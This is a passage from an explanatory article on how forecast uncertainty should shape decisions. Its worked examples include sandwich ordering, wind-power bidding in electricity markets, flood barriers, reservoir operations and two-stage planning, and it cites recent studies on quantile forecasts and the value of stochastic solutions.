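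The cost changes slowly near the optimum. An order of 110 costs only 1.8 more than the best one, so a small error in the 80% quantile adds little cost. The saving over ordering the mean is also smaller when demand is less uncertain. For a product with the same average demand but a standard deviation of 5, the best order costs 7.0 a day and ordering the mean costs 10.0. Saving 3.0 a day may not pay for a better forecasting system.

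### Skewed demand

Demand is often lopsided, with many ordinary days and a few very busy ones. A second product might have demand equal to 80 plus an exponentially distributed amount averaging 20, so that demand never falls below 80 but has a long tail above it. Its mean is still 100 and its standard deviation still 20. The next table compares this product with the normal case for different splits of the two costs, which always add to 5. Savings are relative to ordering the mean.

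| cu | co | Critical quantile | Best order, normal | Saving, normal | Best order, skewed | Saving, skewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 83.2 | 11.9 | 84.5 | 18.9 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 100 | 0 | 93.9 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 116.8 | 11.9 | 112.2 | 4.6 |
| 4.9 | 0.1 | 98% | 141.1 | 35.1 | 158.2 | 29.0 |

When busy days skew demand, the mean is above the median, so the mean is a fairly high order. Ordering it works reasonably well if running out costs a shop more than waste, but badly if waste costs more. If the two costs are equal, the best order is the median, which usually differs from the mean unless demand is symmetric.

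The table also shows roughly how much the shape of the distribution matters. A shopkeeper who wrongly assumed normal demand would order 116.8 units of the product with skewed demand instead of 112.2 at the 80% level, and pay only about 2% more than necessary. At the 98% level, the same mistake means ordering 141.1 instead of 158.2 and paying 13% more. A mean and a standard deviation are therefore nearly as good as the full distribution when the cost ratio is moderate, but the forecaster needs to know the tail when it is extreme.

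### Forecasting the quantile directly

A shop whose costs rarely change needs only one quantile, which a forecaster can estimate with quantile regression. The unequal penalty that this method minimises is called the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ (0.8 for the sandwiches), a forecast q and an actual outcome y, it is

τ × (y − q) if y is at or above q, and (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y is below q.

At τ = 0.8, the pinball loss is 0.8 for a forecast one sandwich too low and 0.2 for a forecast one sandwich too high. Multiplying these by cu + co = 5 gives the shop's costs of 4 and 1. Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2025) point out in *A Set of New Tools to Measure the Effective Value* that, for any user with costs of this kind, the money lost equals the pinball loss times the sum of the two unit costs. If one forecasting model's average pinball loss at the shop's quantile is 10% lower than another's,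 using it cuts the shop's shortage and waste costs by 10%.

The average pinball loss over past days is lowest when q is set so that demand was below it on 80% of those days, by the same argument as for the extra sandwich. If the model uses inputs such as the weekday and the weather, q varies from day to day.

A forecast of one quantile is still a single number. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025), a paper on energy trading, describes quantiles and the mean as the two main kinds of point forecast that traders use. A single quantile suits only one cost ratio. If the shop cut its sandwich price from 5 to 3, a missed sale would cost 2 and the critical quantile would drop to 67%, which the shop could not work out from a forecast of the 80% quantile alone.

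Forecasters therefore often estimate several quantiles at once. *The Hybrid Renewable Energy Forecasting and Trading Competition 2024* (Browell, van der Meer and colleagues, 2025) describes a live contest in which teams forecast the output of a group of British wind and solar farms every day for three months. Each team submitted nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, for every half-hour of the next day, and the organisers ranked the teams by average pinball loss. The winning team trained decision-tree models to predict the nine quantiles directly, with separate models for wind and solar and for each of three weather forecasts, then combined the results using quantile regression. Most of the top teams used similar tree-based methods, but so did many that did badly, so careful implementation mattered more than the choice of method.

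A shop that learns from its own records has an extra difficulty, because they contain sales rather than demand. Suppose the sandwich shop has always ordered 100 sandwiches. It sells out on half of all days and then records 100 sales, whether 101 or 140 people wanted a sandwich. The 80% quantile of recorded sales is therefore 100, so a shop using a model trained on these records would keep ordering 100, at a cost of 39.9 a day. The shop would need other evidence of unmet demand, such as the time of day it sold out.

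### Promising wind power

In most of Europe, a wind farm sells much of its output a day ahead and settles the difference afterwards. Under a two-price system, the farm sells any surplus at or below the day-ahead price and buys any shortfall at or above it. Suppose the day-ahead price is 50 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the surplus price is 40 and the shortfall price is 80. The farm then earns 10 less on each MWh it produced but did not promise, and loses 30 on each MWh it promised but did not produce.

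Wen and Pinson (2025), in *Pooling Probabilistic Forecasts for Cooperative Wind Power Offering*, give the standard solution, which is the newsvendor rule. The farm should promise the quantile at the level

surplus penalty / (surplus penalty + shortfall penalty)

which is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25% here. The wind farm faces the shop's problem with the costs the other way round, since promising too much is worse than promising too little.

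For example, suppose the predictive distribution gives equal chances to an output of 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 MWh. A farm that promises the mean, 50 MWh, pays an average penalty of 480. If it promises the 25% quantile, 30 MWh, the average penalty falls to 360. The output is worth 2,500 on average at the day-ahead price, so the lower bid raises expected income after penalties from 2,020 to 2,140, or about 6%.

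Farms can reduce the penalties by bidding together, because their forecast errors partly cancel. Suppose two farms each have a normal predictive distribution with a standard deviation of 20 MWh. If their errors are independent, their total has a standard deviation of 28.3 MWh. The expected penalty is proportional to the standard deviation, so it is 29% lower for a joint bid than for two separate bids. At the 25% level, each farm alone would promise 13.5 MWh less than its mean, or 27 MWh less in total, whereas a joint bid would be only 19 MWh below the combined mean. Neighbouring farms have similar weather, so their errors are correlated and the real saving is smaller.

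Owners who want to bid together also have to agree on a forecast. Wen and Pinson developed a method that adjusts the owners' forecasts so that the scenarios for single farms add up to those for the group, while correcting the forecasts' bias and overconfidence. The method gave better probabilistic forecasts and higher profits on public data from New York.

### Early trading studies

In *Using medium-range weather forecasts to improve the value of wind energy production*, Roulston, Kaplan and colleagues (2003) ran one of the first simulations of this decision. They converted wind measurements from a test site in Oxfordshire into the output of an idealised turbine, and used British electricity prices for 1999–2000. The simulated farm sold each half-hour's energy in advance at £10 per MWh and bought any shortfall at the market price. A surplus earned nothing, so the best amount to promise was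 the quantile of its forecast output whose level equalled the contract price divided by the expected market price. If the expected market price was £25, the farm would promise the 40% quantile.

They compared several ways of producing the predictive distribution, including the site's long-run record for the time of year and hour, the output of the past 24 hours, and methods based on ECMWF forecasts up to ten days ahead. The most successful method found the 10 past days whose ensemble forecasts were most like today's and used the 480 half-hourly wind power values from those days as the distribution.

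Single forecasts provided most of the gain. Compared with using the long-run record, they doubled the farm's net income at short lead times and still raised it by 75% at three days. Ensembles added as much as 20% more and remained useful for about a day longer, out to six days. Four days ahead, the ensemble user earned more than the user of the long-run record in 80% of weeks. Relying on the past 24 hours was worse than using the long-run record, even one day ahead.

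Promising exactly the amount in the single forecast gave worse results than using that forecast to find similar past days, so a distribution built around a single forecast already captured part of the benefit. The size of the gains depends on a harsh market model in which surplus energy is worthless. On the other hand, the long-run record included data from the test period, which made it harder to beat, and the weather forecasts were for Heathrow Airport, about 100 kilometres from the turbine.

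In *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power* (2007), Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis argued that more accurate point forecasts may cut a wind farm's penalties, but that a predictive distribution allows bidding strategies that raise revenue further.

### The risk ratio

How much further depends on the balance between the two penalties, cu and co. Le Gal La Salle and colleagues call cu / (cu + co) the risk ratio and found that it largely determines whether a probabilistic forecast is worth more than a point forecast.

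The normal sandwich example explains why. An order of 100 leaves the shop 8.0 short and 8.0 over on average, so with costs that add up to 5 it costs 39.9 whatever the split between them. The best order gets cheaper as the split becomes more uneven:

| Risk ratio | Cost of ordering the mean | Cost of the best order |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 39.9 | 39.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 28.0 |
| 95% | 39.9 | 10.3 |
| 98% | 39.9 | 4.8 |

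If the quantity that minimises expected cost is the 50th percentile of the forecast distribution, the full distribution adds nothing to the point forecast. At the 98th percentile, using the point forecast costs about eight times as much as necessary. It is also costly at low percentiles, where a surplus costs more than a shortage.

Le Gal La Salle and colleagues tested this on a simulated 1-megawatt solar plant that sold its output a day ahead in France, Portugal and Switzerland in 2017. The point forecast was the mean of ECMWF's ensemble, and the probabilistic forecast was the same ensemble with its spread corrected. Both contained almost the same weather information, so comparing them mainly measures the benefit of using the distribution. They calculated how much of the penalty cost each forecast removed compared with bidding from historical data, giving more weight to the hours when more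 money was at stake.

The probabilistic forecast removed between 65% and 70% of the cost in all three countries, while the point forecast's performance varied widely. Where the two were closest, the probabilistic forecast removed 69.7% and the point forecast 67.4%. Where they were furthest apart, they removed 68.9% and 4.7%. Penalties in Portugal were mostly close to symmetric, while those in France were often extreme, with one kind of error costing almost nothing. The Swiss penalties clustered around two ratios.

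These gains are probably an upper limit, because the simulated plant knew the penalties for each hour when it bid. Real traders have to forecast them, and a wrong guess at the risk ratio leads them to bid the wrong quantile. Before paying for probabilistic forecasts, a user can easily collect past penalties and check how far the ratio usually is from 50%.

### Markets with a single imbalance price

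Several European markets have recently begun to apply one price to every imbalance, whether a surplus or a shortfall, according to *When and How Should a Power Trader Engage in Arbitrage?* (Heiser, Kazempour and Pourahmadi, 2026). That price may be above or below the day-ahead price, so a farm may make money by delivering more or less than it promised.

Write D for the day-ahead price, B for the imbalance price, y for the output and x for the promise. The farm's income is

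D × x + B × (y − x) = (D − B) × x + B × y

The last term does not depend on the promise, and the rest is linear in x. A risk-neutral farm that is too small to affect prices should therefore promise its full capacity if it expects D to be higher than B, and nothing if it expects the opposite. This decision requires only the mean of the price difference, not a forecast of the farm's own output.

The mean can differ greatly from the typical value. In western Denmark, after a change in the balancing rules in March 2025, the median of D − B was about €17 per MWh, while the mean was about −€3. In most hours a farm would have gained by promising too much, but the losses from occasional spikes in the imbalance price were larger than those gains. A trader who followed the most likely direction in every hour would have lost money on average.

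The British competition included a trading contest as well as a forecasting one, and it used a single imbalance price. Its 3.6 gigawatts of wind and solar were large enough to move the market, so Browell and colleagues made the imbalance price £0.07 worse for every MWh of a team's own imbalance. This limits how far a bid should stray from expected output. The best bid is the expected output minus the expected price difference (imbalance price minus day-ahead price) divided by 0.14. A team that expected the imbalance price to be £7 higher than the day-ahead price should therefore have promised 50 MWh less than its expected output. The best bid again depends only on means, and the teams' quantiles were useful mainly for estimating them.

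Over the three months, the winning team earned £88.8 million at real market prices. Bidding a perfect forecast of output would have earned £92.0 million, and knowing both output and prices perfectly would have earned £105.2 million. Most of the winner's shortfall from that maximum therefore came from not knowing prices. Three teams earned over £500,000 more (about 0.6% of the winner's revenue) than they would have by bidding their median forecast. Browell and colleagues estimate that a team would have needed to improve its output forecasts by more than 10% to gain as much.

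The team in second place mostly bid its median forecast, which came from an AI weather model that few others in the market used. When many wind farms make the same forecast error, the imbalance price moves against all of them, so a farm whose errors are different pays less for them. Several teams that tried to exploit price differences gained £150,000 or less, or lost money.

Traders who bet on price differences usually limit the size of the bet. *Day-Ahead Bidding Strategies for Wind Farm Operators under a One-Price Balancing Scheme* (2025) proposes keeping the bid within a band around the output forecast, with a width that reflects the trader's appetite for risk. Its test on the first half of 2024 used actual prices instead of price forecasts, so the results are much more useful for deciding how to limit a bet than for estimating how often a trader would win one.

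Heiser and colleagues added the option of not betting on the price difference. Their system predicts whether the day-ahead price will be above the imbalance price. If the evidence is weak, it bids the output forecast. Otherwise, a second model sets how far to move the bid from that forecast. They tested the system on a real 7.2-megawatt wind farm paired with a hypothetical plant that turns electricity into hydrogen, using Danish and German prices from April 2025 to February 2026. They retrained it weekly for 22 weeks.

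In western Denmark, the combined plant's average profit was 7% higher than from bidding the output forecast. The system placed a bet in about 39% of hours and picked the right direction only half the time, but it still made money because a correct bet gained roughly €210 an hour and a wrong one lost about €130. The average result in the worst 5% of hours was 19% worse than from bidding the forecast. The wind farm on its own gained less, and in one week, when market conditions were unlike those in the training data, its profit was about 100% lower than from bidding the forecast.

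The 7% is also somewhat optimistic, because in the main test the hydrogen plant knew the actual wind output and imbalance price when it decided how much power to use, which a real plant would not.

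## When a single number is enough

Some users in the earlier examples needed only one number from the forecast. The sandwich shop could use the 80% quantile of demand, and a small wind farm facing a single imbalance price needed only the mean price difference. The cost function determines whether a single number is enough and, if so, which one.

### The number each cost function requires

| Cost of the decision | Example | Number the user needs |
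|---|---|---|
| The square of the error | A trader whose penalty per MWh grows with the imbalance | Mean |
| The size of the error, at the same rate in both directions | A shop for which a missed sale and a leftover cost the same | Median |
| cu per unit short and co per unit over | The sandwich shop | Quantile at cu / (cu + co) |
| Proportional to the uncertain quantity, whatever the action | A choice between two routes when every minute costs the same | Mean |
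| A fixed cost to prevent a fixed loss | The flood barrier | Probability of the event |

The first row has a short proof. Write a for the decision, y for the outcome and μ for the mean of y. The squared error splits into three parts:

(a − y)² = (a − μ)² + 2(a − μ)(μ − y) + (μ − y)²

Now average over all outcomes. The average of μ − y is zero, so the middle part disappears, and the average of the last part is the variance of y. This leaves

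expected cost = (a − μ)² + variance of y

The decision affects only the first term, which is smallest when a = μ.

The median and quantile rows are the newsvendor rule, with equal and unequal costs.

In the fourth row, the expected cost of each action is the mean of y times a factor that depends on the action. Cristian, Harsha and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient End-to-End Learning for Decision-Making*, point out that this factor can be as complicated as the problem requires, as long as the cost is linear in y.

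A courier can choose between a route that takes either 30 or 60 minutes, with equal probability, and one that always takes 50. If each minute costs 1, the mean times are enough to choose the first route, which costs 45 on average. But if a delivery that takes more than 55 minutes also incurs a penalty of 100, the first route costs 95 on average and the second still costs 50. The penalty makes the cost non-linear in travel time, so the mean times no longer identify the better route.

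The mean can also fail when the uncertain quantity limits what the user can do. A courier who hires a van just big enough for the average load will leave parcels behind on about half the days.

### Certainty equivalence

Certainty equivalence means that the best decision under uncertainty is the one the user would make if the outcome were certain to equal its mean. It holds when the cost is linear in the outcome or is a squared error. It also holds when a squared-error cost is combined with a cost for the action itself. If the total cost is k(a − y)² + m × a, for action a and outcome y with mean μ, the best decision is μ − m/(2k), which depends on the outcome only through its mean.

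The British trading contest had this property, because its £0.07 price adjustment made each team's total penalty grow with the square of its imbalance.

Under certainty equivalence, the mean is enough to choose the best decision but not to calculate its expected cost. Suppose an output forecast has the same mean in two half-hours, but a standard deviation of 50 MWh in the first and 300 MWh in the second. If expected prices are also the same, the best bid is the same in both. The expected penalty from the forecast error is 0.07 × 50² = £175 in the first and 0.07 × 300² = £6,300 in the second. A trader who has to set money aside for penalties therefore needs to know the spread, even though it doesn't change the bid.

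A mean can also be enough when the decision with the lowest expected cost is a quantile, if the distribution always has the same shape and width around its mean. If the standard deviation of sandwich demand is 20 every day, the shopkeeper can add 16.8 to each day's mean without forecasting the full distribution.

Adding a fixed margin to the mean forecast is not enough when some days are harder to predict than others. Suppose mean demand is 100 every day, but the standard deviation is 5 on half of the days and 35 on the other half. The best fixed margin is then 10.5, and ordering 110.5 every day costs an average of 33.9. A shopkeeper who knew each day's standard deviation would order 104.2 on the predictable days and 129.5 on the others, at an average cost of 28.0. The fixed margin costs 21% more.

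### Two measures of what the distribution is worth

Operations researchers use two measures to separate the gain from using a distribution from the gain that a better forecast could bring. Both compare average costs over the full range of outcomes:

value of the stochastic solution = cost of deciding from the mean − cost of deciding from the distribution

expected value of perfect information = cost of deciding from the distribution − cost of deciding after learning the outcome

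The table applies them to the sandwich shop, where a missed sale costs 4 and a leftover costs 1, and to the barrier on the day with a 4% risk of flooding.

| | Shop, per day | Barrier, that day |
|---|---|---|
| Decide from the mean | 39.9 | 40,000 |
| Decide from the distribution | 28.0 | 20,000 |
| Decide after learning the outcome | 0 | 800 |
| Value of the stochastic solution | 11.9 | 20,000 |
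| Expected value of perfect information | 28.0 | 19,200 |

A shopkeeper who knew demand in advance would have no shortages or leftovers. A barrier operator who knew the river level in advance would close the barrier only when a flood was coming, at an average cost of 4% of 20,000, or 800.

The first row has to be the average cost of the mean-based decision over all outcomes, not the cost the mean-based planner expects. For the shop, that planner expects zero cost because they assume exactly 100 customers will come.

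Manandhar, Tarim and Walsh (2009), in *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming*, describe the expected value of perfect information as the most anyone should spend on gathering information. For the shop, this limit is 28.0 a day. A forecast that halved the standard deviation of demand to 10 would halve the cost of the best order, so it would be worth up to 14.0 a day.

If a missed sale and a leftover both cost 2.5, the best order for normally distributed demand is the mean, so the value of the stochastic solution is zero. Missed sales and leftovers still cost the shop 39.9 a day on average, all of which perfect information would save. Uncertainty costs the shop the most in this case, even though knowing the full distribution doesn't improve the order.

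A single number is not enough when costs are uneven. At a critical quantile of 98%, the value of the stochastic solution is 35.1, and perfect information would save only another 4.8.

The value can be zero even when demand is not symmetric. For the skewed product described earlier, whose demand never falls below 80, the mean is the 63% quantile. Ordering the mean is therefore optimal if a missed sale costs 3.16 and a leftover costs 1.84.

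The value of the stochastic solution can overstate the practical gain, because it compares the full distribution with planning for the mean and no safety margin. A shopkeeper who habitually orders 10 extra sandwiches would gain only 1.8 a day from using the full distribution, not 11.9.

### A forecast made for one decision

For many problems, one well-chosen number leads to the same decision as a full distribution, and this is the best argument against using full distributions. The number has to suit the decision, so it is usually not the mean. Cristian and colleagues prove this for a class of problems that includes the newsvendor problem. Their result requires that the decision and the outcome be the same kind of quantity, such as a number of sandwiches, and that the best decision for a known outcome be that outcome itself. For example, a shopkeeper who knew that 93 people would come would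 order 93 sandwiches.

For the proof, let d be the best decision under the full distribution. A user who is given d as a point forecast treats it as certain and chooses the best decision for an outcome of d, which is d.

For the sandwich shop, d is 116.8. A forecast of 116.8 customers misses the average by nearly 17, but a shopkeeper who believes it will place the best possible order.

*Forecasting Outside the Box* (Homem-de-Mello et al., 2024) extends the idea to problems in which the user can adjust after the outcome is known, for example by buying extra power at short notice. It shows that some decision is optimal both for the whole distribution and for a single scenario, meaning one complete possible future.

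The shop also illustrates the idea behind this proof. If demand is known, the cost of an order is a V-shaped curve with its lowest point where the order equals demand. Each extra sandwich lowers the cost by 4 below that point and raises it by 1 above it. With uncertain demand, the slope at any order is an average of these two slopes. At the best order the average is zero, because the slope is +1 80% of the time and −4 20% of the time. If a single level of demand equal to the best order replaces the distribution, the bottom of the V is at that order, so the order is optimal for the single scenario too. With many decisions the curve becomes a surface with many flat faces, and the proof uses a scenario that puts the sharpest point of the surface at the best decision.

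The result requires that the cost of later adjustments is linear in their size and that the outcome does not change the unit prices or technical rules of those adjustments. This allows uncertain demand but excludes uncertain resale prices. Some adjustment must always be possible at a finite cost. The first decision must be continuous, which excludes yes-or-no choices such as whether to build a plant. If several decisions are equally good for the single scenario, the user might choose the wrong one, although a small extra term in the cost function can usually prevent this. The result covers a wide class of problems, since most standard test problems of this kind have uncertain demand and adjustment costs that do not depend on the outcome.

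Grid operators commonly take a point forecast of demand and add a margin by judgement. The theorem implies that this is as good as using the full distribution if the margin is the right one. *Application-Driven Learning Applied to Reserves and Demand Prediction* (Dias Garcia, Street and colleagues, 2021) explains why most grid operators still schedule power stations this way. Optimising over a distribution generally means drawing sample scenarios, and different samples can give different schedules. Companies may not accept a schedule that switches their plants on or off depending on the sample, and a point forecast with a stated reserve requirement is easier to check.

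A tailored scenario also makes large problems much quicker to solve. In *Boiling Down Uncertainty*, Hemmati Golsefidi and Pisinger (2026) used a generative model to look for one artificial scenario that could replace 200 real ones in six kinds of planning problem. In each round, the program proposed a scenario, found the best decision for it, calculated that decision's average cost over all 200 real scenarios, and then adjusted its proposal.

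In a problem about where to put charging stations for electric cars, each real scenario was a day of hourly demand at 40 locations. After 20 minutes of searching, the decision from one artificial day cost on average 0.59% more than the best decision for all 200 days. In two other kinds of problem, both with very many yes-or-no choices, the artificial scenario usually gave a better decision than a conventional solver found in two hours with all 200 scenarios.

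The method did worst at deciding which of 200 power generators to switch on and when. With one artificial scenario, the cost was 13.3% above the optimum, and with three it was 7.0% above. Each round of the search took about two minutes on this problem, so there was time for only about ten, and the results were still improving when it stopped.

### The limits of a tailored forecast

These results all still require some knowledge of the whole distribution. The proof by Cristian and colleagues starts from the best decision under the distribution, and Homem-de-Mello and colleagues acknowledge that finding their scenario directly is as hard as solving the original problem. Hemmati Golsefidi and Pisinger's search evaluates every candidate on all 200 scenarios. The exception is a forecasting model trained on the cost of past decisions, which can learn to produce the right number without first estimating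 the distribution. Quantile regression is the simplest example.

A single-number forecast suits only one set of costs, however the forecaster finds the number. The price cut considered earlier, from 5 to 3, lowers the shop's best order from 116.8 to 108.6. A shopkeeper who kept using the old forecast would pay 23.5 a day, against 21.8 for the best order and 23.9 for ordering the mean, so the tailored forecast loses most of its advantage over the mean. A national weather service would need a separate tailored forecast for each user, and a new one each time a user's costs changed.

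Tailored numbers can also be dangerous to reuse, because they may describe something that cannot happen. Suppose 200 people come to the shop every day and each buys either a sandwich or a salad. Mean demand for each is 100, with a standard deviation of 20, and both have the same costs as before. If customers who find their choice sold out leave without buying anything, the shop should order 116.8 of each. The two tailored forecasts add up to nearly 234 customers, although only 200 come. They are right for ordering, but a manager who used them to plan staffing would hire too many people. Homem-de-Mello and colleagues likewise note that the optimal scenario can be statistically impossible and can ignore the relationships between quantities.

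For some decisions, no single forecast of the outcome leads to the best choice. The barrier operator's sandbags cost 5,000 and halve the damage. With a 2% chance of a flood, doing nothing costs 20,000 on average, closing the barrier costs 20,000, and laying sandbags costs 15,000. But no single forecast of the river level would lead the operator to choose sandbags, because the operator does nothing if the forecast is below 4 metres and closes the barrier if it is above. Sandbags are a hedge, which is useful only because the operator doesn't know what will happen. Insurance is another example, since nobody certain about the future would buy it. *Forecasting Outside the Box* cites simple problems published by Wallace in 2000 for which no single scenario gives the right decision.

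The operator could make the sandbag decision from a single number if it were a forecast of damage instead of water level. The cost of each option is linear in the damage, so the mean damage, 20,000, is enough to choose between them. But calculating that mean requires combining the distribution of river levels with this operator's damage at each level.

### Measured gains

Published values of the stochastic solution range from about 1% to nearly 100%. The low figure comes from *Securing the Flow* (Sharma and Lau, 2026), which models how a country resembling India could protect its energy imports against the closure of shipping routes such as the Strait of Hormuz. The model has nine disruption scenarios, and the planner reserves transport capacity and fills storage in advance, then reroutes crude oil, gas and fertiliser once it is clear which routes are open.

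Planning for the average scenario led to 13 reserved transport links, and planning for all nine scenarios led to 18. The second plan cost about 1.3% less, and perfect information would have saved another 0.03%. With sets of 27 and 81 scenarios, the two figures were similar, at 1.6% and 0.02%.

The gains are probably small because most of the cost is unavoidable. In the paper's main, risk-averse version, the advance commitments cost about 1,550 out of a total of roughly 58,000, and the rest comes from transport and shortages after the disruption. Extra routes are cheap compared with that total, so the planner can reserve enough to prepare for nearly any disruption.

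Toplu-Tutay, Hasenbein and colleagues (2026) found much larger gains in their hospital study, *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience*. They modelled floodwalls for hospitals and nursing homes in Texas, using 27 equally likely storm scenarios. A planner spends a fixed budget on walls, and each storm then causes damage, closures and evacuations wherever the water is higher than the wall.

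| Budget for walls | Saving from planning with all scenarios | Share of the average-based plan's losses | Further saving from perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $210 million | 27% | $121 million |
| $300 million | $564 million | 74% | $22 million |
| $600 million | $755 million | 99% | $10 million |

The average-based plan does badly because it uses the average flood depth at each building. Suppose a hospital floods to 9 feet in 3 of the 27 storms and stays dry in the other 24. Its average depth is 1 foot, so the planner builds a 1-foot wall, and the hospital still closes in all three storms. Based on the table, the plan leaves expected losses of about $766 million at every budget. This implies that it spends no more than $50 million, after which the planner sees nothing left to protect.

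The percentages in the table overstate the better plan's advantage. The losses do not include the cost of the walls, and with a budget of $600 million the better plan spends at least $500 million more on them. After a single average storm it is ahead by perhaps $200 million, not $755 million, although the walls would also protect the buildings in later storms. The model also assumes that no building already has flood protection and that any water above the wall closes the building completely. Both assumptions probably increase the estimated gain.

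Averages are also misleading for anything that grows by multiplication, such as an epidemic. If cases are equally likely to stay level or to triple every two weeks, and the rate is the same throughout, 100 cases will become either 100 or 2,700 after six weeks, an average of 1,400. A planner who assumed the average rate, a doubling every two weeks, would expect 800. *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (Yin and Büyüktahtakın, 2021) found that a plan for Ebola treatment centres in West Africa based on many possible transmission rates was better than one based on the expected rate.

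All three studies compare the costs of plans inside a model whose scenarios and probabilities the researchers chose, and no government or hospital has tested the plans against each other. They also compare planning with the full distribution to planning that ignores uncertainty completely. Flood engineers usually design walls for a rare flood, such as one with a 1% chance of happening each year, and never for the average one. The gain from using all 27 storms would be smaller compared with that practice, and Toplu-Tutay and colleagues did not measure it.

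## Decisions made in stages or tied together

The shopkeeper orders only once, but many users can correct a decision later at a cost. A power company that has booked too little generation can start extra plants the next day, and a reservoir manager who has kept too much water can release some before the next storm. The best choice today depends on what those corrections would cost. It can also depend on how several uncertain quantities vary together, which separate forecasts for each day or place leave out.

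### Fixing something now and correcting it later

Operations researchers call this a two-stage problem. Islip, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Scenario Generation for Two-Stage Stochastic Programming*, give its standard form. The user makes a first decision x, learns which scenario s has come about, and then makes the cheapest available correction. The best x minimises

cost of x today + Σ p(s) × (cost of the best correction in scenario s, given x)

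summed over all the scenarios. This is still the expected-cost rule, but the cost in each scenario now comes from a smaller decision problem that the planner has to solve in advance.

Suppose a power company must book slow-starting plants today at 40 per MWh, which it pays whether or not it needs the power. Tomorrow it can start fast plants at 100 per MWh, but these can supply only 30 MWh. Any remaining shortfall causes power cuts, which cost 3,000 per MWh. The company has four scenarios for tomorrow's demand.

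| Slow power booked | Cost today | Later cost if demand is 80 (30%) | 100 (40%) | 120 (20%) | 150 (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 103 MWh | 4,120 | 0 | 0 | 1,700 | 54,000 | 9,860 |
| 120 MWh | 4,800 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3,000 | 5,100 |
| 150 MWh | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |

A company that books the mean demand of 103 MWh pays almost twice as much as necessary on average, because in the highest-demand scenario the fast plants reach full capacity and customers go without 17 MWh. The best booking is 120 MWh. Booking one more MWh would cost 40 and would save 100 of fast power in only one scenario out of ten.

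A planner who had the whole distribution but forgot about the fast plants would book 150 MWh to avoid a 10% chance of power cuts. Because the company can correct its decision later, it can commit to less today and save 900.

A computer usually solves such a problem as one large calculation, with a single copy of today's decision and a separate copy of tomorrow's decisions for each scenario. Having only one copy of today's decision stops the plan from booking 80 MWh in one scenario and 150 MWh in another, which would require knowing tomorrow's demand today. *Decision-Focused Forecasting* (Peršak and Anjos, 2024) uses the standard terms "here-and-now" for decisions like today's, whose results depend on something not yet observed, and "wait-and-see" for decisions like tomorrow's.

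### When separate forecasts are not enough

Suppose a reservoir has room for 100 more units of water and cannot release any during a storm. Each of the next two days has a 10% chance of an inflow of 80 units, and otherwise has none. The reservoir can hold the inflow from one wet day, but two wet days bring 160 units and it overflows.

If the two days are independent, the chance of an overflow is 10% × 10% = 1%. If a single storm either hits on both days or misses the area, the chance is 10%. If the storm can hit on only one of the days, the chance is zero. All three cases have the same forecast for each day and the same average total inflow of 16 units.

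Whether the days are independent or move together can change the decision. If an overflow does 1,000,000 of damage, and releasing 60 units beforehand wastes water worth 20,000, the manager should release the water when the chance of an overflow is above 2%. The manager should therefore keep the water if the days are independent and release it if they move together. Better forecasts of each day separately would not show which is the case.

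Separate forecasts are enough when the costs add up. A sandwich shop that throws away its leftovers every evening can treat each day on its own, because the expected total cost is the sum of the expected daily costs, however the days are related. The reservoir is different because both days' inflows use the same spare room. Different places can also share a limit. In northern California, the Yuba and Feather rivers meet below two large dams, and the levees downstream have to contain the combined flow, so whether they hold depends on whether both rivers peak at the same time.

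The user therefore needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination of outcomes. An ensemble provides one, since each member is a complete scenario covering every day and place. The user has to run each member through the reservoir from start to finish, then count the overflows. Summarising the members day by day loses the links between days. For example, if the 95% quantile of inflow is 80 units on each of two days, a planner who adds the quantiles gets 160, but the probability that total inflow exceeds 160 could be anywhere from zero to 10%.

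A forecaster who has only a separate distribution for each day can approximate the dependence between days by drawing values from each distribution and pairing them in the order that past records suggest. If wet days have usually come together, the forecaster puts the highest draws together.

### Waiting for a better forecast

Postponing a decision is itself a two-stage plan. Suppose the flood-barrier operator can close today for 20,000, or wait for tomorrow's forecast and close then for 60,000, because a late closure means overtime pay and stranded ships. Tomorrow's forecast will give no false alarms but will miss 10% of floods, each of which does 1,000,000 of damage. If today's probability of a flood is p, waiting costs on average

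p × (0.9 × 60,000 + 0.1 × 1,000,000) = 154,000p

| Chance of a flood today | Close today | Never close | Wait for tomorrow's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 1,540 |
| 4% | 20,000 | 40,000 | 6,160 |
| 30% | 20,000 | 300,000 | 46,200 |

An operator who cannot wait should close at any probability above 2%, but one who can wait should close today only if the probability is above 20,000 / 154,000, or about 13%. At 4%, an operator who can wait should keep watch instead of closing today.

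The threshold for closing today depends heavily on the quality of the later forecast. It would be about 25% if that forecast missed only 2% of floods, but under 4% if it missed half. Tomorrow the operator can no longer wait and the ordinary rule applies with the higher cost, so the operator should close if the probability of a flood is above 60,000 / 1,000,000, or 6%.

In the 1980s the meteorologists Allan Murphy, Richard Katz and Edward Epstein and their colleagues developed versions of the cost–loss model that cover many periods. One complication is a loss that can happen only once. Suppose a frost destroys a fruit grower's whole crop, worth 100,000, and protecting it costs 2,000 a night. Let E be the average cost of protection and damage over the rest of the season if the crop survives tonight. Protecting tonight costs C + E, and not protecting costs pL + (1 − p)E, so the grower should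 protect when

p > C / (L − E)

On the last night, E is zero and the threshold is 2%. Earlier in the season, when E is 20,000, the threshold is 2.5%, because a grower who loses the crop tonight does not have to pay to protect it on later nights. A grower who treated each night separately would protect slightly too often.

The physical system limits how long a decision can wait. *Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations* (Talbot and Yeates, 2026), a set of slides from the US Army Corps of Engineers, calculates this limit for Lake Mendocino, a reservoir in northern California. Releasing the extra water takes two days, and the water then takes one to three days to flow past Guerneville, a flood-prone town downstream. Managers therefore need forecasts that are skilful three to five days ahead.

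### Lake Mendocino

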